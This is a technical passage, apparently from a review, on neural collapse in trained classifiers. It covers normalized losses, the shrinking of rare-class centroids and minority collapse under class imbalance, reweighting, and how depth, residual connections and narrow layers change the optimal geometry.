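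NTCE: −ln [exp(v_y·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v_y·uⱼ/τ)], with j running over the whole batch

NONL: the same, with j running only over examples of other classes

In NTCE, the sum includes examples of class y itself, so the loss partly pushes those examples away from their own class's row. They make up a third of the batch with three classes of equal size, but only a thousandth with 1,000. NONL removes them from the sum. With classes of equal size and features that can vary freely, all three normalized losses are lowest at a simplex.

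The table compares test accuracy in percent and the effective rank of the centred centroids, which measures how many directions they spread evenly across. A simplex has the maximum effective rank, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Rank, CIFAR-10 | Rank, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.6 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 8.6 | 57.1 |
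| NormFace | 94.8 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 9.0 | 96.2 |
| NTCE | 94.7 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 9.0 | 99.0 |
| NONL | 94.9 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 9.0 | 99.0 |

Fixing the lengths clearly helps with 100 classes. On ImageNet, NormFace alone accounts for most of the accuracy gain. With ten classes, training with cross-entropy already gives close to the maximum rank.

The evidence on within-class collapse is weaker. Koromilas and colleagues report that the variation inside CIFAR-10 classes has an effective rank of 22.5 under cross-entropy and 4.0 under NONL, but effective rank reflects how many directions the variation spans, not how large it is. The distances they measured between features of the same class do favour NONL, at 0.16 compared with 0.69 for cross-entropy.

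The theoretical argument also assumes a penalty that does not apply to the features. Standard weight decay acts on the earlier layers too, and Zhu and colleagues found that it produces much the same collapse as penalizing the features directly. The SGD and Adam runs on Fashion-MNIST, like the 2020 measurements, used cross-entropy and reached low NC1 values. Unconstrained feature lengths therefore seem to slow collapse, especially with many classes, but do not rule it out.

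Hui and colleagues found that collapse hurts transfer, but NONL raised mean accuracy on eight new tasks from 67.0% to 70.7%. Another method in the comparison fixes the rows of W at a simplex. Its centroids were also close to a simplex, but it scored only 54.6%. Closeness to the simplex alone evidently does not determine how well features transfer.

### Evidence for two, three and four classes

The evidence best supports reaching neural collapse with SGD, given enough weight decay and training time, or with Adam and coupled weight decay. Batch normalization before the final layer helps if the decay also covers its scales, and normalized losses help most with many classes. But nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with ten or more classes. The exceptions are Pan and Cao's artificial four-class datasets and Garrod and colleagues' four-class simulations. None of these experiments compares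 optimizers on two or three classes, and none reports the lengths of centroids before centring, so how often a class's centroid ends at the origin cannot be determined from them.

The update rules suggest that the optimizer matters in these cases. In the free-features model with three classes, SGD needed hundreds of thousands of steps to grow a spare unit for the stuck class, because the gradients are tiny. Adam rescales tiny gradients, so it could grow the unit much faster unless batch noise dominates its averages. With two classes, the penalized loss is the same for the axes and origin configurations, and coupled decay gives the unit no net push. Under AdamW, the penalty doesn't affect the sign of the adaptive update, so the loss alone would switch the unit on.

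Coupled decay in Adam can also revive a unit that is dead on the whole dataset, even when all its weights decay. For example, incoming weights (−1, −1, 1.5) give −0.5 on the input (1, 1, 1). SGD and AdamW shrink all three weights by the same fraction, so the result stays negative. With coupled decay in Adam, the dead unit's only gradient comes from the penalty. Once earlier gradients have faded from Adam's averages, Adam rescales the penalty gradient so that every weight moves by the same amount. After each weight has moved 0.6 toward zero, the weights are (−0.4, −0.4, 0.9) and the same input gives 0.1, so the unit is active again.

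## Unequal class sizes and the shrinking of rare-class centroids

When all classes have the same number of examples, moving one centroid to the origin never lowers the penalized loss. When class sizes differ, the penalized loss can be lowest with a centroid at the origin, so a zero centroid doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

### Centroid length and class size

Dang and colleagues solve the case of cross-entropy with non-negative features and no final bias. Let nₖ of the N training examples belong to class k, let λ_W and λ_H be the penalties on the final weights and on the features, and let λ = √(λ_Wλ_H). At the optimum, the centroids are still at right angles, but class size determines pₖ, the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes on an example of class k:

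pₖ = λN · √((K−1)/(Knₖ)).

The margin Mₖ and the length of the centroid follow from it:

Mₖ = ln((K−1)(1/pₖ − 1)),

‖μₖ‖² = Mₖ · √((K−1)λ_W/(Kλ_Hnₖ)).

A class with a hundredth as many examples as another therefore has ten times the error probability. The smaller margin shortens the rare class's centroid. But the feature penalty is summed over examples, so long features add less to the penalty in a class with few examples, which lengthens the centroid. With squared error, rarer classes have longer centroids, but Dang and colleagues point out that this does not always hold with cross-entropy.

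The margin reaches zero when pₖ = (K−1)/K, the error probability of a uniform guess. The centroid is exactly zero if

nₖ ≤ (K/(K−1)) · λ²N².

Take a common class with 5,000 images, a rare class, and both penalties at 0.0005:

| Rare images | Length of common centroid | Length of rare centroid | Probability of correct class, common | Probability of correct class, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 95% | 95% |
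| 500 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 97% | 91% |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 97% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 97% | 60% |
| 13 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 97% | 51% |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0 | 97% | 50% |

As the rare class loses images, its centroid first grows to almost twice its original length and then shrinks to zero. When the rare class has 12 images or fewer, the network cannot recognize it.

The threshold grows with the square of N, so extra data for the common class can push the rare centroid to zero. With 10,000 common images, the rare class would need 51 images instead of 13 to keep a nonzero centroid.

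### When a unit is worth its penalty

The threshold also follows from the spare-unit calculation used earlier for equal classes. Suppose class k has its centroid at the origin, and a spare unit has a small activation x on its examples and outgoing weights v. If g is the gradient of one such example's loss with respect to its logits, the unit can lower the mean loss by up to (nₖ/N)‖g‖x‖v‖. Its penalties add at least λ√nₖ · x‖v‖. The unit can therefore lower the penalized loss only if

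√nₖ · ‖g‖ > λN.

Without a bias, all logits are equal at the origin and ‖g‖ = √((K−1)/K), which gives the threshold of Dang and colleagues. When the classes are the same size, either every class meets this condition or none does, so a penalty strong enough to make one centroid zero makes all of them zero.

### With a free bias, the common class can be at zero

An unpenalized final bias can reverse which class ends at the origin. With two equal classes, every division of the logit difference between the two centroids had the same penalty. With unequal classes, the penalty on class k's share is proportional to √nₖ, so the total penalty is smallest when the whole difference is assigned to the rare class. The common class then ends at the origin, where its classification depends only on the bias.

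With 5,000 common and 50 rare images, this optimum gives the correct class a probability of 99.7% on common images and 75% on rare ones. The zero centroid does not reduce training accuracy for either class.

For three or more classes, the spare-unit condition gives a partial answer. If the penalties are weak, all classes except the common one have the same size, and the common class has more than K − 1 times as many examples as each of the others, then the arrangement with the common class's centroid at the origin is a local minimum of the penalized loss, but not necessarily the global one.

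### Minority collapse

The angles between classifier rows change before any centroid shrinks to zero. Dang and colleagues show that, in a classifier without a bias, row wₖ is proportional to K√nₖμₖ − Σⱼ √nⱼμⱼ. With two classes of 5,000 images, two of 50 and both penalties at 0.0005, the rows of the common classes are 126.5° apart and those of the rare classes only 28.3° apart, although all the centroids are at right angles to one another. With 33 or fewer images per rare class, both rare centroids are zero and their rows coincide.

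Fang and colleagues had earlier studied a model whose features may be negative, and named the merging of its rare-class rows "minority collapse". They found numerically that the rows merge at a finite imbalance ratio, the size of a common class divided by that of a rare one. Their proof of merging covers only the limit as this ratio goes to infinity.

*Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) gives the exact threshold at which rare classes merge, for penalized features and two groups of classes with at least two classes in each. The rare classes merge once the size of each, nₖ, falls below λ²N². With ten classes, the threshold for non-negative features is 11% higher.

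The merged rows point away from the features of the common classes. In the model that allows negative features, the rare-class features can point the same way, so they first merge into one nonzero feature that still separates the rare classes from the common ones. This feature reaches zero only under a stronger penalty. In the model with non-negative features, the rare-class features cannot point that way, and without a bias they go directly to zero.

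In both cases the network gives all merged classes equal probabilities, so it cannot reach zero training error. The overall error can still be small because the rare classes contribute few examples.

### Imbalance ratios in trained networks

Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet models on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three, five or seven common classes out of ten. Each common class kept all its images, 6,000 in Fashion-MNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The rare-class rows merged when the ratio of images per common class to images per rare class was large enough. For a VGG13, they merged at a lower ratio when weight decay was ten times stronger. With seven common classes, the rows of a ResNet-18 merged fully at a ratio of 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST (two images per rare class) and 5,000 on CIFAR-10 (one image per rare class).

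They also kept five or six images per rare class and increased the number per common class from the same amount to 1,000 times as many. Test accuracy on the rare classes fell, in some cases below 10%, even though those classes had as many training images as before.

Whether rare classes merge depends on the strength of the penalty as well as the ratio of class sizes, and a ratio of 3 can be enough if the penalty is strong. Hong and Ling trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a direct penalty on the features (λ = 0.005) and 100 images in each of five rare classes. Their formula predicts that the rare classes merge at about 300 images per common class, and the experiment agreed.

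Another run by Hong and Ling suggests that rare centroids can reach the origin in a real network, though the evidence is indirect because they did not report centroid lengths. The run had five classes of 500 images each, five of 100 each, and λ = 0.0063. Before the bias was added, the logits on rare-class images were around 10⁻⁷, while the rare classes' logits on common-class images were around 10⁻³. In the model with unrestricted features, these two groups of logits become zero together. With non-negative features, which a ResNet-18 has, only the first group becomes zero, because the rare classes' features are zero but their rows of the classifier's weight matrix are not.

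Non-negative features may also explain a mismatch they found. Their theory predicts that all ten classes collapse at λ = 0.0075 for this dataset, and at 0.0102 with three common and seven rare classes. The networks collapsed at smaller values of λ, at or below 0.0069 in the first case and between 0.0086 and 0.0094 in the second. The spare-unit condition, with their bias penalty included, gives 0.0067 and 0.0087.

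Dang and colleagues ran experiments with class-size ratios of 5, 10, 20 and 50, using 500 images per common class and as few as 10 per rare class. The measured geometry approached the predicted one, but the experiments did not test the zero centroid, because every class was at least about 100 times the threshold size given by the formula.

### Reweighting or a new start

If a class centroid is stuck at the origin although a better arrangement exists, a new random start or a wider layer can help. If the zero centroid is optimal, a successful new run will return to it. For unrestricted features, Hong and Ling extend the strict-saddle theorem of Zhu and colleagues to classes of unequal size, so the choice of starting weights cannot prevent merging. Preventing it requires changing the objective or adding data for the rare classes.

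A weaker penalty lowers the threshold directly. Reweighting instead multiplies each example's loss by a factor that depends on its class. In the example with 5,000 common and 12 rare images, factors proportional to 1/√nₖ raise the correct-class probability on rare images from 50% to 97%, the same as for the common class. Factors proportional to 1/nₖ overcorrect, giving 99.8% on rare images and 95% on common ones, because the feature penalty still applies to many more common images than rare ones.

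The best factors depend on how the model limits feature length. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, fix every feature and row at length 1, which removes the feature penalty. They prove that factors of 1/nₖ then make the simplex optimal for any class sizes. Classes with no examples remain a problem because their rows all coincide at the optimum.

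Restoring the geometry on the training set does not guarantee better test accuracy. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, trained a ResNet-32 on versions of CIFAR-100 whose class sizes fall off gradually. Their own method adjusts the factors during training to equalize the classes' weighted losses, and adds weight to classes that appear in few batches. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three ratios between the largest and smallest class:

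| Factors | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
| 1/nₖ | 47.7 | 38.2 | 25.3 |
| 1/√nₖ | 47.9 | 42.5 | 35.7 |
| Adaptive | 52.6 | 47.9 | 43.1 |

Oversampling, which repeats the images of rare classes, has a similar limit. Fang and colleagues used it on Fashion-MNIST at a ratio of 1,000 and raised a VGG11's accuracy on rare classes from 15–20% to 31–57%. They picked the best of four repetition rates by test accuracy, and the rate that fully balanced the classes was never the best.

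Without a penalty, reweighting may change only how fast a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analyze free features with squared error and no penalty, and find the same final logits with and without reweighting. They also trained a small network with cross-entropy on four MNIST classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without reweighting, the network separated the two common classes from each other by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it had improved on all four classes by step 70. Rare classes that look merged early in training may therefore only need more time.

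Reweighting also cannot help a class on which every unit is dead, because a zero gradient multiplied by a larger factor is still zero. If a rare class is already in that state, training may need to restart with new class weights.

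## Deep networks and narrow feature layers: when the simplex is not optimal

The proofs that the simplex is optimal assume that the penalty applies to the features and one weight matrix, and that the features have enough dimensions to form a simplex. However, ordinary weight decay acts on every layer, and some last hidden layers have far fewer units than there are classes. In both cases, a network can reach an optimal arrangement that is not a simplex.

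### The penalty on a product of matrices

Suppose L weight matrices follow the free features H, with no ReLU between them, so that the logits are Z = W_L···W₁H. With L = 1, this is the unconstrained features model without a bias. If every matrix has the same penalty, the cheapest way to produce a given Z has a total squared norm of

(L+1) · Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/(L+1)),

where the sᵢ are the singular values of Z, which measure how strongly it stretches each of its independent directions. The exponent comes from sharing the work equally. To write a number s as a product of L+1 factors with the smallest sum of squares, each factor must be s^(1/(L+1)).

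Depth increases the penalty on small singular values relative to large ones. The penalty on a singular value of 0.01 is 1% of the penalty on a singular value of 1 when L = 1, 10% when L = 3, and 40% when L = 9. In a very deep network, every nonzero singular value adds nearly the same penalty, so the total is nearly proportional to the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of Z. The penalty therefore favors a low-rank Z, an effect called low-rank bias.

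The simplex has K − 1 equal singular values, but rank two is enough to classify any number of classes. If the centroids are different points on a circle and each classifier row equals its centroid, every centroid has its largest dot product with its own row. Without a final bias, rank one is enough only for two classes, because all positive multiples of a logit vector favour one class and all negative multiples favour another. The simplex therefore has the lowest possible rank with two or three classes, so depth can favour a lower rank only with four or more.

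### Opposite pairs and polygons

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, compare the simplex with a cross-polytope, which is a square for four classes and an octahedron for six. The two classes of each pair lie at opposite ends of a line, and the lines of different pairs are at right angles. Each example then has logit β for its own class, −β for the opposite class and 0 for all others.

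At the same margin m, the simplex has K − 1 singular values of size m, while the cross-polytope has K/2 of size 2m. The cross-polytope is cheaper if

(K/2) · 2^(2/(L+1)) < K − 1.

Garrod and Keating prove that, for cross-entropy with linear layers, the simplex is not optimal with six or more classes if L = 2, or with four or more if L ≥ 3. When the number of classes K is odd, the unpaired class gets its own axis.

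Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, find the same thresholds without weight decay. Gradient flow then tends toward solutions of a minimum-norm problem, as in the single-layer model, and the cross-polytope achieves a margin of 1 with smaller norms. They also study the limit of infinite depth, assuming within-class collapse, equal feature lengths and a symmetric logit matrix with no negative eigenvalues. In that limit, the best arrangement spaces the classes evenly around a circle.

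The table gives the squared norm that each matrix needs for a margin of 1, with one example per class:

| L | 4 classes, simplex | 4 classes, square | 10 classes, simplex | 10 classes, opposite pairs | 10 classes, regular polygon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.00 | 9 | 10.00 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.17 | 9 | 7.94 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.83 | 9 | 7.07 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.52 | 9 | 6.30 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.30 | 9 | 5.74 | 3.8 |

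Ji and colleagues found that this same square is a saddle in the single-layer model. Its angles are still narrower than the tetrahedron's, but a deep stack of layers can place its corners farther from the origin for the same weight norms. With three classes, the regular polygon is an equilateral triangle, which is the simplex.

### ReLU layers can restore the rank

*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) had earlier shown that depth can make collapse suboptimal for squared error. Its model has no biases and a ReLU after every hidden layer, so collapse here means centroids at right angles to one another. The logits must have rank K to match the K labels, which are also at right angles. If the layers were purely linear, they would all need that rank, but a ReLU can raise the rank just before the final layer, so earlier layers can have lower rank.

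Their construction is easy to follow for six classes. The middle layers use four units, and each class activates a different pair of them:

| Class | Middle layers | Unit for class 1, before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

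The last hidden layer has one unit per class. Each unit adds the two units of its class in the previous layer and subtracts the other two. Before the ReLU, the six centroids form an octahedron. After the ReLU, each class activates only its own unit, so the centroids form the axes configuration. The last hidden layer has therefore collapsed in the usual way, but the middle layers carry only four directions instead of six.

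For ten classes, the construction uses five middle units. Each unit in the last hidden layer adds three of them and subtracts the other two, so it fires for three classes. If two classes share a middle unit, the cosine between their last-layer centroids is 1/3, so the centroids are not all at right angles.

Garrod and Keating extend their own result to ReLU layers, under an assumption about how ReLU changes the global mean. The proofs cover the following cases:

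| Loss and layers | Collapse is not optimal for |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, linear | K ≥ 6 with L = 2; K ≥ 4 with L ≥ 3 |
| Cross-entropy, ReLU | K ≥ 17 with L = 4; K ≥ 10 with L ≥ 5 |
| Squared error, ReLU | K ≥ 10 with L = 3; K ≥ 6 with L ≥ 4 |

The constructions work above these thresholds, but collapse can also fail below them. In numerical experiments with squared error, Súkeník and colleagues found arrangements better than collapse for as few as three classes when L ≥ 4, and for seven or more when L = 3.

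*Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) proves, however, that collapse remains optimal at any depth when there are only two classes, again with squared error and no biases. With L = 2, in Tirer and Bruna's model, collapse is optimal for any number of classes under the same loss.

Low rank is compatible with within-class collapse (NC1), since merging the features of a class adds no new direction. Súkeník and colleagues prove that every optimum of their model has NC1 in the last hidden layer.

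They also trained a ResNet-20 followed by five fully connected layers, using ordinary weight decay on all weights. All five layers reached NC1, but the class means in the third layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, compared with 10 under full collapse. The decay rates were high, at 0.08 and 0.04, and on CIFAR-10 the rank dropped below 10 only when weight decay was strong.

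### Depth favours a centroid at the origin

The two-class theorem assumes that the network has no final bias. Adding an unpenalized one changes how the axes and origin configurations compare under the penalty formula. If the hidden layers have no biases, a zero feature stays zero, so a class at the origin needs no weights in those layers. Every other class needs a path of nonzero weights through all the matrices.

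Suppose each class with a nonzero centroid uses its own units in every ReLU layer. For a margin of 1, each matrix needs a squared norm of

- K · ((K−1)/K)^(1/(L+1)) in the axes configuration,
- (K−1) · 2^(1/(L+1)) in the origin configuration.

| L | 2 classes, axes | 2 classes, origin | 3 classes, axes | 3 classes, origin | 4 classes, axes | 4 classes, origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.45 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4.24 |
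| 2 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 2.62 | 2.52 | 3.63 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 2.71 | 2.38 | 3.72 | 3.57 |

The first row is the single-layer case. Here, tilting the nonzero centroids toward each other slightly lowers the objective of the origin configuration for three and four classes but does not change the order. With a second penalized matrix, the origin configuration has the lower objective for two and three classes, and with a third it does for four.

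This calculation applies to the model and compares only these two arrangements. Others may have a lower objective, and a penalty on the final bias would raise the objective of the origin configuration. But the result means that in a plain deep ReLU network with few classes, a centroid at the origin does not necessarily mean that training failed.

### Why training still finds collapse

Garrod and Keating give three reasons why gradient descent often reaches the simplex in deep models where it is not optimal. The first is that the simplex can be stable. When the penalty is weak, their linear model has collapsed solutions where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downward in any direction. In the single-layer model, the only such points are the global minima.

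Their second reason is that, in wide layers, the simplex has a larger set of solutions than a lower-rank arrangement does. A rank-r arrangement can pass through any r directions of each hidden layer, so many different weights give the same logits. The set of these weights gains dimensions as the layers get wider, and gains them faster for higher ranks. In very wide layers, the set for the simplex has (K−1)/r times as many dimensions as the set for a rank-r arrangement. For ten classes and the arrangement of opposite pairs, this ratio is 1.8.

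Finally, as the penalty weakens, the losses of all the arrangements approach zero, and the curvature of the loss around the simplex and around the opposite pairs shrinks at the same rate. If all solutions are about equally good and equally flat, training may end in the most common kind. Garrod and Keating call this a heuristic explanation, since a larger set of solutions need not attract more starting points. In their simulations with ten classes and L = 2, the simplex became more frequent with wider layers and, in general, with weaker penalties.

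The 2026 analysis by Garrod and colleagues follows the training path without weight decay, from the special starting points described earlier, where equal pattern weights give the simplex. The relative growth rate of a weight a now contains the factor a^((L−1)/(L+1)), which is 1 when L = 1 and √a when L = 3. With L = 3, a pattern with four times the weight of another therefore grows twice as fast in relative terms early in training, and the gap widens. For four classes and L = 3, their stability condition implies that the simplex attracts nearby arrangements only once the margin exceeds 2.

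Wide layers counteract this effect. Garrod and colleagues prove that deep models with very wide layers also move toward a simplex early in training when they start from very small random weights, as described earlier for one layer. With such wide layers, all patterns start out nearly equal, so there is little difference to amplify before the margin is large enough for the simplex to be stable.

Their experiments with a ResNet-20 and extra ReLU layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with both predictions. More layers lowered the effective rank of the mean logits, and wider layers generally raised it. Among 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with a lower effective rank tended to do worse on test images.

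### Residual connections remove the cost of depth

In a network without residual connections, every layer needs nonzero weights to pass the features on. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged.

Ten plain layers with equal weights double a number if each multiplies it by 2^(1/10) ≈ 1.072, and the squares of their weights add up to 11.5. A residual block multiplies by 1 plus its weight, so ten blocks each need a weight of only 0.072, and the squares add up to 0.05. With 100 layers, the sum is 101 for plain layers and 0.005 for residual blocks.

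Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, use this difference to prove that greater depth can bring optimal solutions closer to collapse. Their networks apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each example's activations and rescales them to a fixed length. As the number of residual blocks grows, the penalty needed to move the training examples to any chosen arrangement goes to zero. Only the penalty on the final layer remains, and the problem becomes a single-layer model with features of fixed length. For both cross-entropy and squared error, every global optimum then approaches neural collapse, and its distance from collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L, where L is now the number of blocks.

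The theorem covers actual training inputs instead of free features. It requires classes of equal size and distinct inputs or, for transformers, a unique label for each context, which excludes ordinary language-model training. Layer normalization makes features negative in some coordinates and gives them all the same length, so they can form a simplex around the origin, but no class can collapse to the origin itself.

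The result with constant weight decay applies to blocks with one weight matrix. The feed-forward part of a standard transformer block has two, so its effect depends on the product of two weights. To add 0.072 to the multiplier, both weights must be about 0.27, and ten such blocks have a total squared norm of 1.4. This total doesn't vanish with depth, so the proof requires weaker weight decay in deeper networks for all layers except the last. Súkeník and colleagues also give a dataset on which networks with two-matrix blocks do not approach collapse under constant weight decay.

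They tested the prediction with networks of 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, training each for 5,000 epochs. The collapse measurements improved with depth, although for the film reviews they reported only the runs that converged.

Residual connections may also explain why Papyan and colleagues did not observe low-rank arrangements in their measurements. Garrod and colleagues point out that most of those networks had such connections, and that VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse. They propose this explanation as a question for further work.

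### Too few dimensions for a simplex

A layer with fewer than K − 1 units cannot hold a simplex of K centroids, and the arrangements that form instead resemble those that depth favours. In experiments by Garrod and colleagues, deep linear models that ended training at rank r had nearly the same margins, relative to logit size, as a single-layer model with only r feature dimensions.

*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where the number of classes is between d + 2 and 2d, for d feature dimensions. "Orthoplex" is another name for the cross-polytope. All features and classifier rows have length 1, and there are no biases. The logits are w·h/τ, where w is a classifier row, h is a feature vector and τ is a constant called the temperature. Lowering the temperature scales up the logits.

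With d + 2 or more classes, some pair of centroids must be at most 90° apart, by another bound of Rankin's. Alcala and colleagues prove that in the limit of zero temperature, the optimal arrangements are exactly those in which no two centroids are less than 90° apart, and that each row equals the features of its class. Many arrangements satisfy this condition. Those with the lowest cross-entropy at a positive temperature consist of K − d simplexes at right angles to one another.

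The temperature determines the sizes of these simplexes. Below some threshold, one simplex is as large as possible and the others are opposite pairs. Above a second threshold, the sizes are as equal as possible. The smallest case with a real choice has six classes in four dimensions:

| Class | Tetrahedron and pair | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1, −1, 0)/√3 | (−1/2, √3/2, 0, 0) |
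| 3 | (−1, 1, −1, 0)/√3 | (−1/2, −√3/2, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, −1, 1, 0)/√3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1/2, √3/2) |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1/2, −√3/2) |

At a low temperature, almost all the remaining loss comes from the nearest wrong classes, which are at 90°. The tetrahedron and pair arrangement has 8 pairs of classes at that angle and the two triangles have 9, so the tetrahedron and pair arrangement is better. At a high temperature, the loss depends mainly on the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of classes. This sum is 1.67 for the tetrahedron and pair, where the two opposite classes contribute 1, and 1.5 for the two triangles, so the two triangles are better.

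The formula of Alcala and colleagues gives these losses:

| Temperature τ | Tetrahedron and pair | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9373 | 0.9361 |
| 0.5 | 0.40912 | 0.40918 |
| 0.2 | 0.0203 | 0.0211 |
| 0.1 | 0.000124 | 0.000137 |

The order of the two losses reverses near τ = 0.51. At τ = 0.2, all six classes have the same loss in the two triangles, but in the other arrangement each class of the tetrahedron has a loss of 0.017 and each class of the pair has a loss of 0.027. The theorem about temperature compares only arrangements without angles below 90°, so some other arrangement could have a lower loss at a positive temperature.

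With fewer classes, the optimal arrangement does not depend on the temperature. Four classes in two dimensions form a square, and five in three dimensions form a triangle plus two opposite points on the axis perpendicular to it.

None of these groups is possible with ReLU features, because the centroids in each group sum to zero and ReLU features cannot be negative. A ReLU layer with K − 1 units and a final bias can produce the origin configuration, as in the earlier example with three classes and two units, but not the axes configuration, which needs at least one unit per class. The theorems of Alcala and colleagues do not show which arrangement is best in such a layer, because they assume unrestricted features of fixed length and no bias.
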